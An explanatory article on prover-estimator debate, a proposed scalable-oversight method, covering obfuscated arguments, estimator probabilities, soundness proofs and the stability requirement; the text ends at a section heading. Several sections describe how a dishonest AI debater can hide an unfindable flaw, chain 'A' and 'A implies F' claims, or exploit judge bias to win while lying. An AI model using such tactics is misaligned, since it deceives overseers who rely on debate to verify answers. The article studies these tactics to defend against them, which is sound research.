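# Stability and redundancy requirements in prover-estimator debate

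## What goes wrong when a debater chooses how to split up a claim?

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer truthfully when the people training them cannot check the answers. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its answer into simpler statements. A second, the estimator, assigns probabilities to those statements, and a human judge settles only the smallest questions. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the method in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem. In both versions, an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors about the parts cannot overturn the whole. One way to make an argument stable is redundancy, which means giving the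 conclusion more support than it needs. The stability requirement addresses a problem that researchers ran into with an older form of debate.

### Judging an answer too large to read

People can teach an AI system some tasks by example, such as by labelling photographs for it to imitate. They can teach others by rating its attempts, since a person can see whether a simulated robot did a backflip without knowing how to make it do one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worried about tasks where even rating fails, because the answer is too hard to understand or its flaw too subtle to notice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so an expert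 would have to read the whole document carefully to judge a single training example. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising work of this size with limited human judgement.

Debate is one such method, in which two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Irving and his co-authors compare it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but if two champions play the game out, the novice can tell who won by counting the score. Their central claim, which they leave to be tested by experiment, is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

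In the 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine how a debate about software might narrow. A coding system submits a large change to a program, and a reviewing system objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces through the function, and the reviewer attacks a single line of the trace, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to look up a version number and never needs to read the program.

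Recursive debate turns this narrowing into a fixed procedure. The prover (Alice, in most of the papers) states a claim and splits it into subclaims, simpler yes-or-no statements which together settle it. Her opponent, Bob, picks the subclaim that he thinks is false. She splits that one in turn, and they go on until they reach something the judge can answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, use a toy example about counting primes, which with the gaps filled in looks like this:

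- Claim: there are 9 primes from 1 to 20. (False; there are 8.)
  - Subclaim: 5 of them lie from 1 to 10. (False; 4 do.)
    - 3 lie from 1 to 5. (True.)
    - 2 lie from 6 to 10. (False; only 7 does.)
  - Subclaim: 4 of them lie from 11 to 20. (True.)
    - 2 lie from 11 to 15. (True.)
    - 2 lie from 16 to 20. (True.)

The width of this tree, *q*, is 2 because each step splits a claim into two subclaims. Its depth, *d*, is the number of successive splits before the judge can answer, which is also 2. If the halves add up to 9 and 9 is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. Bob therefore always has a false subclaim to pick, and the judge looks at five numbers instead of twenty.

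A tree of width *q* and depth *d* has up to *q*<sup>*d*</sup> questions at the bottom, and the judge answers only one of them. With ten subclaims per step and six steps, that is one question out of a million. A computation of a million steps, halved repeatedly, needs only about twenty splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits, using a related protocol. Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, the other gives the address of a gate that is wrong, and the judge reads the address and that gate's output and two inputs. This takes log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

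The 2018 and 2026 results both assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, Irving and colleagues proved that perfectly played debate lets a fast judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One of their own examples shows why the assumption matters. When they scale up the prime-counting debate to all numbers of *n* bits, the judge still only has to add, subtract and test one number. But Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and the best algorithm they cite for counting primes takes a time that grows roughly as 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. For large *n*, a real debater can't do that count, so he doesn't know which half to challenge.

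### A flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest prover can create this situation on purpose, even when the original question is easy. Take a number *x* that is the product of two large random primes, and ask whether *x* is prime. The Miller–Rabin test can answer this quickly by checking whether *x* has certain arithmetic properties that all primes have. If *x* lacks one, it must be composite, but the test doesn't reveal its divisors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the RSA encryption system depends on that.

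Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. She cuts the numbers between 1 and *x* into *q* intervals and offers *q* subclaims, each stating that one of the intervals contains no factor of *x*. Both debaters have run the test, so they know that at least one subclaim is false, but Bob doesn't know which. Whatever interval he picks, Alice cuts it into *q* smaller ones and makes the same claim about each, until only one number is left and the judge tries dividing *x* by it. If Bob ever picks an interval without a factor, the last number won't divide *x*, and Alice will win despite lying.

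Bob can't reliably pick a false subclaim at each step, because he could then follow his choices to a factor of *x*, which would break RSA. The smaller factor of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, is below 2<sup>1024</sup>, so if each step halved the range, Bob would need to make about a thousand correct choices in a row. An argument like this, which both debaters know contains an error that neither can feasibly locate, is called an obfuscated argument.

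*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains why a judge cannot let Bob win just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. With the roles reversed, an honest debater might argue that RSA-2048 is composite by proving that the primality test works. A dishonest opponent can answer that he is sure one step of the proof is wrong, though he cannot tell which. In both cases the judge hears a long argument and an opponent who alleges an error he cannot locate. Any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost certainly right in the dishonest one. The judge could tell them apart only by checking a great many steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

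Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble. An honest debater could perhaps persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is far easier to check than a search for factors, so failing to find an error is informative only in the first case. But the trick does not depend on factoring. They give a purely logical recipe for defending any false statement F. The dishonest debater chooses an unrelated statement A that is as likely true as not, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because an implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. When the opponent challenges either one, the debater splits it in the same way, using a new statement that is as likely true as not. After two rounds there are four subclaims, and exactly one is false, with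 each equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, still with only one false.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in experiments with human debaters, which began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Researchers from the team and paid contractors played the experts. One expert argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one, before a judge who did not know the subject. After trying several kinds of material, the team settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics and mislead most people. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

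Free-form debates were unreliable. The first judges were online workers who tended to rush, but the problem persisted when the team brought in clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on the debates. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, and one who was asked whether an answer would change if the ice varied in density pretended not to understand the question and replaced it with another. Dishonest debaters also exploited ambiguous wording. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and its trapped air, and they would use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

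The researchers answered each trick with a rule. To stop debaters from dodging, they broke the debate into rounds, each about one narrow claim taken from the round before. To stop debaters from shifting their meanings, they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has not seen what came after, so it cannot tailor its answer. Human experts have no copies, so the team proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. When debaters stated probabilities, a rule that the better forecast wins turned out to favour exaggeration, because a debater who says 99.99 per cent when the true probability is 98 per cent beats an honest opponent 98 times in 100. A different scoring formula removed that advantage. Other rules barred debaters from making true statements that add up to a misleading impression and from asking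 the same question indefinitely.

Obfuscated arguments still worked under all of these rules. The rules make a debater commit to a meaning or a number, and a debater with an obfuscated argument can do so safely because her argument is sound nearly everywhere her opponent might challenge it. The honest debater doesn't know where the error is, and no rule about conduct reveals it.

In the physics debates, the dishonest debater would pick a subclaim that was probably true if her answer was right and about equally likely to be true or false if it was wrong. She would argue that the subclaim supported her answer, then do the same one level down. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. The two honest trees they drew for comparison each had around 30 entries with less than half of the tree filled in,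 and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater at the bottom, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

This evidence consists of worked examples, not a measured error rate, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. It also doesn't show that debate is useless with human judges. In a later experiment with hired competitive debaters from New York University, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges did significantly better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, though only in one domain. The 2020 work does establish that a dishonest expert can often build such an argument in ordinary language, without cryptography. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one could trust a large argument only if it was small enough for a debater to find a single flaw,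 or robust enough to be right unless it had many. The second condition is close to the more precise requirement later called stability.

### Writing the whole argument down

One way to avoid the problem is to forbid the splitting. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, and each step has to be small enough for a person to check. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. "Doubly efficient" refers to the honest debater and the judge. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more (on the order of *T* log *T*), and the number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows. Both guarantees hold even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

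Obfuscation fails when Alice has to write out her argument in full, because Bob can predict what a human judge would say about each line and so find the flaw. The factoring trick fails too, because Alice would need a line for every candidate divisor to show that no number divides RSA-2048, and she could never finish.

Human judges do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered the case where each judgement goes one way only with some probability. Alice might then shade many probabilities by amounts too small to detect, and the errors could add up over a long argument. To prevent this, they require that the final probability move by at most *K* times the largest error in any single judgement. The average answer in a large survey easily meets this condition, but whether an odd number of people answered yes does not, because one changed reply reverses it. The number of human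 judgements the protocol needs grows with the square of *K*, so checking a fragile computation can take many judgements. The later prover-estimator protocol has a related requirement, called stability.

Doubly-efficient debate is limited by the length of the transcript. It covers only arguments that a person could in principle check by reading the full transcript, and Alice has to produce that transcript. In the software example, she could no longer wait for an objection and then defend one function. She would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano had foreseen this limit. When a reader suggested in 2020 that both sides write everything down at the start, the reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write.

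This gives up more the further an AI system's reasoning is from anything a person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the same team, considers an extreme case in which the human-readable argument is about as long as all the system's training text, but the system has learned shortcuts that reach the answer quickly. Recursion seems to solve this problem. Suppose the system's reasoning takes a thousand steps, and each would take a thousand more to explain to a person. The full explanation would take a million steps, but if Alice writes only her own thousand and then expands the one that Bob disputes, she writes about two thousand.

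But she can again choose what goes into those thousand steps. She can fill them with questions that neither debater can answer and get exactly one wrong, and, as with the intervals, Bob can't tell which one. The same post considers letting Bob test whether she can solve problems of that kind by giving her similar ones with solutions he has secretly planted. This works in some cases but not in others. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true.

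## How does prover-estimator debate deal with a flaw nobody can find?

Bob can express what he knows by giving probabilities. If he is sure that one of ten subclaims is false but has no idea which, he can give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't do this reliably, so she gains nothing on average by lying.

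### The rules

The debaters first need an agreed rule for deciding from the subclaims whether the claim is true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions two simple ones, which count a claim as true if all of its subclaims are true or if most of them are. The debate rules below come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 version of prover-estimator debate. In the 2025 version, Bob stated his probabilities in a different form.

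The debate opens with a small reward for Alice if Bob's estimate favours her answer.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
3. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random, using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

The debate then runs for *d* rounds, numbered down from *k* = *d* to *k* = 1. Each round is about one claim, to which Bob has already given a probability *p*<sub>*k*</sub>. In the first round, *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the probability from step 2.

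4. Alice calls *p*<sub>*k*</sub> too low (*c* = +1), too high (*c* = −1) or about right (*c* = 0).
5. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
6. Bob gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible pattern of true and false answers to the *q* subclaims.
7. The protocol draws one pattern from this distribution and applies the agreed rule. *M* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
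8. Alice receives *r*<sup>*k*</sup> × *c* × (*M* − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>).
9. She picks one subclaim for the next round. Its marginal probability, which is the total probability of all the patterns in which it is true, becomes *p*<sub>*k*−1</sub>.

The last subclaim is small enough for the judge.

10. Alice calls *p*<sub>0</sub> too low, too high or about right, and the judge answers the question. She receives *c* × (*J* − *p*<sub>0</sub>), where *J* is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise.

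Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's, so he wants to keep hers as low as possible.

Step 8 checks whether Bob is consistent. He gave *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for the claim as a whole, and *M* comes from what he now believes about its parts. If the two agree, *M* equals *p*<sub>*k*</sub> on average, and no call earns Alice anything on average. If he gives the whole claim 0.2 but his beliefs about the parts imply 0.7, a call of "too low" earns her 0.5 × *r*<sup>*k*</sup> on average. She has to make the call before she sees the new distribution, so she can't wait for a small inconsistency to appear and then bet on its direction.

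A similar precaution protects the judge's check. Alice has to supply the piece of evidence the judge looks at, but she doesn't see the debate that led to it. She therefore can't adjust the evidence to suit the question under dispute, and all of it has to come from one fixed body of proof.

The ratio *r* equals 1/ρ, where ρ is the stability constant, the largest factor by which errors about subclaims can be magnified in the conclusion. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the opening reward is 1/256, the stakes in the rounds are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's check is worth up to 1. Each stage counts four times as much as the one before, so that an honest prover who catches Bob late can make up for what she lost early. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the authors' blog post on the paper (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), uses *r* for the inverse ratio, which is greater than 2, and counts the rounds upwards.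 The stakes there also rise from round to round, but *r* corresponds to ρ here.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the judge can answer each subclaim directly, so there is only one round.

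Bob knows the claim is false, for example because he has run a primality test, so he gives it probability 0. The opening draw therefore always goes against Alice's answer, and she gets no opening reward. She then says his 0 is too low. She loses nothing by this, because *M* can't be less than 0. Then she presents her ten subclaims.

Bob's best reply is to say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten patterns with one false subclaim and 0 to the other 1,014. Each subclaim is true in nine of the ten patterns, so its marginal probability is 0.9. The conclusion is false in all ten, so its probability is 0. This matches what Bob said at the start, so Alice earns no reward from the consistency check.

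Alice now picks a subclaim for the judge and must say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If she says "too low", nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says "too high", her gains become losses and her losses become gains, so the average is still zero.

Bob has to be accurate about the parts and the whole at the same time. The table shows what Alice can earn on average if he gives other distributions over the same ten subclaims.

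| What Bob says | Each subclaim | The conclusion | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are true | 1 | 1 | *r* + 0.1 |
| All ten are false | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each is false with probability 0.1, independently of the rest | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35*r* |
| Exactly one is false, each equally likely | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob accepts every subclaim, he contradicts his own view that the conclusion is false, and the judge may also find him wrong on the subclaim Alice picks. Giving every subclaim a low probability is even worse for him, because nine of the ten are true and Alice only has to call one of his probabilities "too low". The third row shows why the protocol asks for a joint distribution, which lets Bob state that the errors exclude one another. Ten separate probabilities of 0.9 are each correct, but if the subclaims were independent, all ten would be true only about 35 per cent of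 the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

Bob can reply the same way when the debate goes deeper. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim with probability 0.9 and splits it into ten smaller ones, again with at most one flaw that nobody can find. Bob gives 0.9 to the pattern in which all ten are true and 0.01 to each pattern with a single false one. Each smaller subclaim then gets 0.99, and the conclusion gets 0.9, as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if Alice keeps hiding the flaw and picks subclaims that are in fact true, Bob's error shrinks from 1/*q* to 1/*q*<sup>2</sup> and so on, so she has less and less to gain.

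In the example, a lying Alice would be right nine times out of ten to say "too low", but a wrong call loses her nine times as much as a right one gains, so her expected payoff is no better than that of a fair bet. Brown-Cohen and Irving summarise this loosely by saying that her guesses about the direction of Bob's errors are no better than a coin flip, which describes her payoff rather than her accuracy.

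Alice does better if she knows something that Bob doesn't. Suppose she knows that the flaw is among the first five subclaims. Each of those is true with probability 0.8, so if Bob says 0.9, she can pick one, call it too high and earn 0.1 on average (0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1). If Bob has the same information, he gives 0.8 to the first five and 1 to the rest, and she again earns zero on average.

A reader of the blog post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same or very similar models. He thought this could hold if Bob could see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice were a much stronger or very different model, he expected that Bob could not defend against some arguments. The guarantee needs some version of the condition he called "B knows what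 A knows".

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

The ten subclaims were easy to handle because their uncertainty was regular. In a real debate, Alice might have a scattered mix of useful and misleading hints about many subclaims. Bob then needs probabilities with no error that she can find and exploit. An idea from research on prediction makes this requirement precise.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what it means for an algorithm to say that a particular patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years. The patient will survive or not, and nobody can repeat the five years to see how often each happens. They compare two sets of records, one listing patients with their real outcomes and the other listing the same kinds of patients with made-up outcomes drawn from the algorithm's probabilities. If a medical board with limited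 computing power can't tell the two sets apart, the observed outcomes give it no grounds for rejecting those probabilities.

Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible examination separates the two groups. An algorithm that gives everyone a probability of one half passes the test, although it is off by one half for every patient. Bob does the same when he gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9.

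Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels by how much the board may see. At the first level, it sees only the patients and their outcomes. At the second, it also sees the algorithm's prediction for each patient. At the third, it may ask for predictions about any other patient, and at the fourth, it may read the algorithm's code. At the first two levels, an algorithm only somewhat larger than the board's tests can always pass them, however complicated the real causes of survival are. They also show that, under plausible assumptions, the size required at the third and fourth levels can't be kept to a polynomial in the size of the tests and the precision demanded.

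Alice is at the second level because she sees the probabilities Bob states in the current debate, but the rules don't let her ask him for others. The theory therefore treats anything she might do to exploit his errors as a test. Each test takes a question, a set of answers and Bob's stated distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth, up to a tolerance δ, if every test in the chosen family has an average on true answers that differs by less than δ from its average on answers drawn from his distribution.

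At this level, indistinguishability is closely related to multicalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the statements to which she gives a probability of 0.9 are true. Multicalibration requires this within many groups as well. In the debate, one such group is the subclaims that Alice chooses to challenge. If Bob gives 0.9 to some of these subclaims and only 80 per cent of those are true, Alice's choices contain information that Bob has to take into account.

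### Why a suitable estimator must exist

Brown-Cohen and colleagues must show that Bob can find such probabilities with roughly Alice's resources. If he had to work out every true answer, the proof would be useless, since the subclaims may be intractable. Their proof uses online gradient descent, a standard way of improving a guess by correcting one error after another.

The procedure starts by giving every pattern the same probability, so with ten subclaims each of the 1,024 patterns gets 1/1,024. It then looks for a test on which Bob's current probabilities and the true answers differ by at least δ. If it finds one, it raises the probabilities that the test shows are too low, lowers the others, and rescales them all to add up to 1. It repeats this until no test in the family shows a difference that large.

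In the hidden-flaw example, one simple test checks whether exactly nine of the ten subclaims are true. This happens about 1 per cent of the time under the starting distribution (10 patterns in 1,024), but always in reality. The procedure therefore moves probability towards the ten patterns with a single false subclaim, and after enough corrections each has probability 0.1. Telling these patterns apart would take a test that can find the flaw, and by assumption neither Alice nor anything built from her strategy can find it. The procedure therefore ends with the same reply that Bob gave above.

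The procedure can make only about 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections, because its average error must shrink as it takes more steps but can't drop below δ. Gradient descent has a standard guarantee that the average error over *T* steps is at most a constant times the square root of 2<sup>*q*</sup>/*T*. The error can't drop below δ because the procedure only takes a step when it finds an error of at least that size. The limit on corrections depends on the number of subclaims and how precise Bob must be, not on how hard the subclaims are to answer.

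Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because it measures how far Bob's probabilities are from the truth at each step, and finding the true answers to hard subclaims would take an exponential amount of computation. The finished estimator doesn't need those answers. It is a circuit that contains a list of corrections and produces its probabilities by applying them one by one to the uniform distribution, using Alice's strategy as it does so. Someone who knew all the answers could write down the list, and because the list is short, a small circuit with the right behaviour exists even if nobody knows how to find it. Training would have to reach an equally good estimator by other means, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

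*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) traces the underlying fact to a 2009 theorem by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan. Under the theorem, any yes-or-no function, however hard to compute, has a fairly small stand-in whose random answers no test up to a given size can distinguish from the function's own. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) covers functions with several bits of output, for which the stand-in grows exponentially with the number of bits. Bob's circuit likewise grows exponentially with *q*, so each split has to stay narrow.

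In the 2009 theorem the stand-in is also larger than the tests it has to fool, so in debate Bob needs more computing power than Alice. Several results suggest that this can't be avoided if the size of the tests is fixed in advance. Dwork and Tankala get around these results by letting the size depend on the function, and obtain stand-ins that fool much larger tests. However, the range of possible sizes is enormous. For stand-ins that fool tests of up to the hundredth power of their own size, with a tolerance of one tenth, the limit they give is *n* raised to the power 10<sup>300</sup>, where *n* is the length of the question. A result with a limit that large seems unlikely to help anyone train an estimator.

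### The soundness guarantee

Soundness puts a ceiling on what Alice can earn by lying. In the 2026 version it takes the following form. Fix any strategy for Alice, any distribution of questions and any margin η greater than zero. Let *P* be the proportion of questions that she answers correctly. Then there is an estimator, computable by a circuit that can consult Alice's strategy, against which

Alice's average total reward < *P*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

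With ρ = 4 and three rounds, ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> is 256. An Alice who answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly can expect at most 0.8/256, or about 0.0031, plus η. An honest prover whose arguments are all stable can secure 1/256, or about 0.0039. Honesty is therefore sure to be the better choice only if η is smaller than the difference, about 0.0008, and a smaller η requires a larger estimator.

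The proof works because each of Alice's rewards is one of the tests that Bob's probabilities must pass. She gets the opening reward when an answer drawn from his probability matches hers. On average, this happens about as often as her answer matches the truth, so her expected opening reward is at most *P*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + δ.

For each later round, suppose the protocol used the true answers to the subclaims instead of drawing answers from Bob's distribution. Alice's average reward would change by less than δ, since otherwise her reward formula would be a test that tells the two apart. With true answers, the agreed rule gives the true answer to the claim, so her reward would depend only on whether Bob's earlier probability for that claim was too low or too high. That probability came from a distribution that also had to pass the tests, including one that picks the subclaim Alice would pick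 and makes the call she would make. Her average reward from that call is therefore also less than δ, which makes her average reward for the round less than 2δ. The same reasoning applies to the judge's check. Over the whole debate, Alice's average reward from her calls is roughly 2*d*δ, and Bob can keep that below η by choosing δ small enough.

This argument does not assume that Alice's split is stable. The ten-subclaim example is extremely fragile, since one false subclaim overturns the conclusion, and Alice still gains nothing from it. Bob's probabilities have to pass tests that include the agreed rule, so they must give the right conclusion on average even when the rule magnifies small errors. Stability matters only for the honest prover, who may be unable to earn her minimum without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe it as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety.

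Soundness alone is easy to get, however, because a judge who rejected every argument would never reward a lie. Beth Barnes wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness, which means still accepting honest arguments. She had never denied that one could be safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. The soundness theorem is valuable because the same rules also reward an honest prover, and how valuable it is depends on how many honest arguments qualify.

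"Correct" in the theorem also means correct according to the judge's answers. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people consistently rated gloomy claims as improbable. He thought Alice could steer the debate to points where the judge was inconsistent, then penalise Bob either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. He thought it could spoil the result even if someone did the full exponential calculation instead of holding a debate, although some protocols may be able to tolerate part of the error.

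### True on average, not for every question

Suppose Alice lies on a thousand questions like the ten-subclaim example, each time picking a subclaim at random and claiming that its probability of 0.9 is too high. On about 100 questions she picks the false subclaim and gains 0.9, and on the other 900 she loses 0.1. Her total is zero, as the theorem implies, but the judge still rewards her heavily for lying on those 100 questions, so someone who trusted the winner of a single debate could easily be misled.

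Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the judge can tell who is right on each question. They claim that the rewards are correlated with the truth, so training on many questions pushes Alice towards correct answers. She could still lie about rare kinds of question. If one kind makes up a thousandth of the total, always lying about it reduces her average opening reward by only about a thousandth of its maximum, and a difference that small could fall within the margin η. A good average therefore gives little assurance if those rare questions are the dangerous ones.

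The guarantee is also weaker because the theorem doesn't provide a single estimator that works against all of Alice's strategies. It shows only that for each strategy, some estimator limits her success. The corrections in Bob's circuit come from tests built from Alice's strategy, so he may need new corrections when she changes it. The matching solution in game theory is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then responds to it.

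In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, and left making that precise as an open question. By October, four of the six authors had a protocol that does not need one. Li and colleagues say that it covers exactly the same stable problems, but that its soundness holds for each question separately. Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice states an answer to each subclaim, and Bob checks how easily errors in those answers could overturn her conclusion. If the argument's fragility exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there.

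When ten subclaims must all be true, Bob is equally likely to pick each one. If the limit permits an argument that fragile, he picks the false subclaim one time in ten, wherever it is and whatever Alice knows about it. Over *d* rounds, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and repeating the debate brings that probability close to 1. His method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, so it is a dominant strategy. Li and colleagues argue that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, though their paper supports this with theory and reports no training runs.

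## Why must an honest argument be stable, and how is stability measured?

In the earlier example, the claim holds only if all ten subclaims are true. Suppose that this time they are. Alice correctly answers yes and could defend any of the ten. Bob can still reply as he did when she was lying, giving the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. His estimate for each subclaim is then off by only 0.1, but his estimate for the claim is off by 1.

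### What the denial costs Bob

Suppose the debate has one round before the judge's check, and the protocol uses ρ = 2. The opening reward is then 0.25, the stake in the round is 0.5, and the judge's check is worth up to 1. An honest prover whose argument is stable can secure at least 1/ρ<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25.

In this debate Alice gets less than half of that. As in the dishonest case, Bob's reply leaves her with nothing from the opening or the consistency check. But any subclaim she picks is now true, so she earns 0.1 from the judge's check by calling his estimate of 0.9 too low.

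The honest prover cannot earn more than 0.1, because all ten subclaims offer that same reward. Under the soundness theorem, a prover who gets half of her answers wrong can earn at most 0.125 plus the margin η. Since 0.1 is below that limit, someone reading the rewards could not tell which of the two was honest.

Now suppose Alice has nine subclaims, all true, and the agreed rule needs only a majority of them. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to say that at least five are false. He minimizes what Alice can earn by saying that exactly five are false and that every group of five is equally likely. He therefore gives each subclaim a 5/9 probability of being false. When Alice picks one and the judge finds it true, she earns 5/9, or about 0.56.

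The table gives her average total for this and some other replies. In each case she says Bob's probability is too low, because the right answer is yes.

| Bob's reply | All ten must be true | Most of nine must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim and every subclaim | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim, then accepts every subclaim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Denies the claim, and spreads enough doubt over the subclaims to be consistent | 0.1 | 0.56 |
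| Accepts the claim, then spreads the same doubt over the subclaims | −0.15 | 0.31 |

In the last row, Bob contradicts himself in the direction that Alice didn't bet on. She gains 0.25 from the opening and loses 0.5 in the round. With nine subclaims the judge's check more than makes up for the loss, but with ten it returns only 0.1. She could avoid this loss by calling a probability of 1 "about right", which would leave her with 0.35, but that doesn't help her if Bob denies the claim from the start.

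The shortfall gets worse in longer debates. If Alice splits each claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and does this three times, Bob can deny the claim with an error of 0.1 on each subclaim at the first split, 0.01 at the second and 0.001 at the third. Because he is consistent throughout, Alice's only reward is 0.001 from the judge. With ρ still at 2, an honest prover should be able to get 1/16, or 0.0625.

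Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe what stability would look like in the software debate. Alice would supply enough tests that, even if Bob doubted whether any single one proved much, together they would still make it likely that her code works. To deny that it works, Bob would then have to be badly wrong about many of the tests.

### The definition

The 2026 version defines stability for one split at a time. Bob may give any joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims, as long as each subclaim's marginal probability is within some error ε of its true value (1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false). The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such distribution, the agreed rule gives the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρε.

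With ε = 0.1, Bob can make a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims false with certainty, so that split is 10-stable and no better. With nine true subclaims and a majority rule, his best option is to say that a random group of five is false with probability 0.18 and that otherwise all nine are true. Each subclaim is then false with probability 0.18 × 5/9 = 0.1, and the conclusion is false with probability 0.18, so ρ is 1.8.

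If the nine errors were independent, the probability of five or more occurring together would be less than one in a thousand. The definition doesn't use this lower figure, because Bob states the whole joint distribution and may claim that errors come in groups. An argument therefore has to hold under the worst grouping he can choose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definition with drug trials. If the conclusion follows the majority of the trials and two thirds of them support the drug, ρ is 4. Suppose eight of twelve trials found that the drug works. If two of those eight are wrong, the trials are tied at six each and no majority supports the conclusion. Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that two of the eight are wrong and that every pair is equally likely, which makes his probability for each of the eight trials off by only a quarter.

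The figure of 4 is exact only if a tie is possible and would overturn the conclusion. With six favourable trials out of nine, overturning the conclusion again takes two reversals, but Bob can spread them over only six trials. He therefore has to be wrong by a third on each, so ρ is 3.

The 2025 version compares stability to a check that scientists make when they combine many studies, in which they leave out each study in turn to see whether the overall conclusion changes. The eight-to-four result passes easily, since at least seven favourable trials remain against four. But this check leaves out only one study at a time. Two errors can still overturn the conclusion, and ρ accounts for all the ways they might.

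### Why an honest prover can count on her minimum

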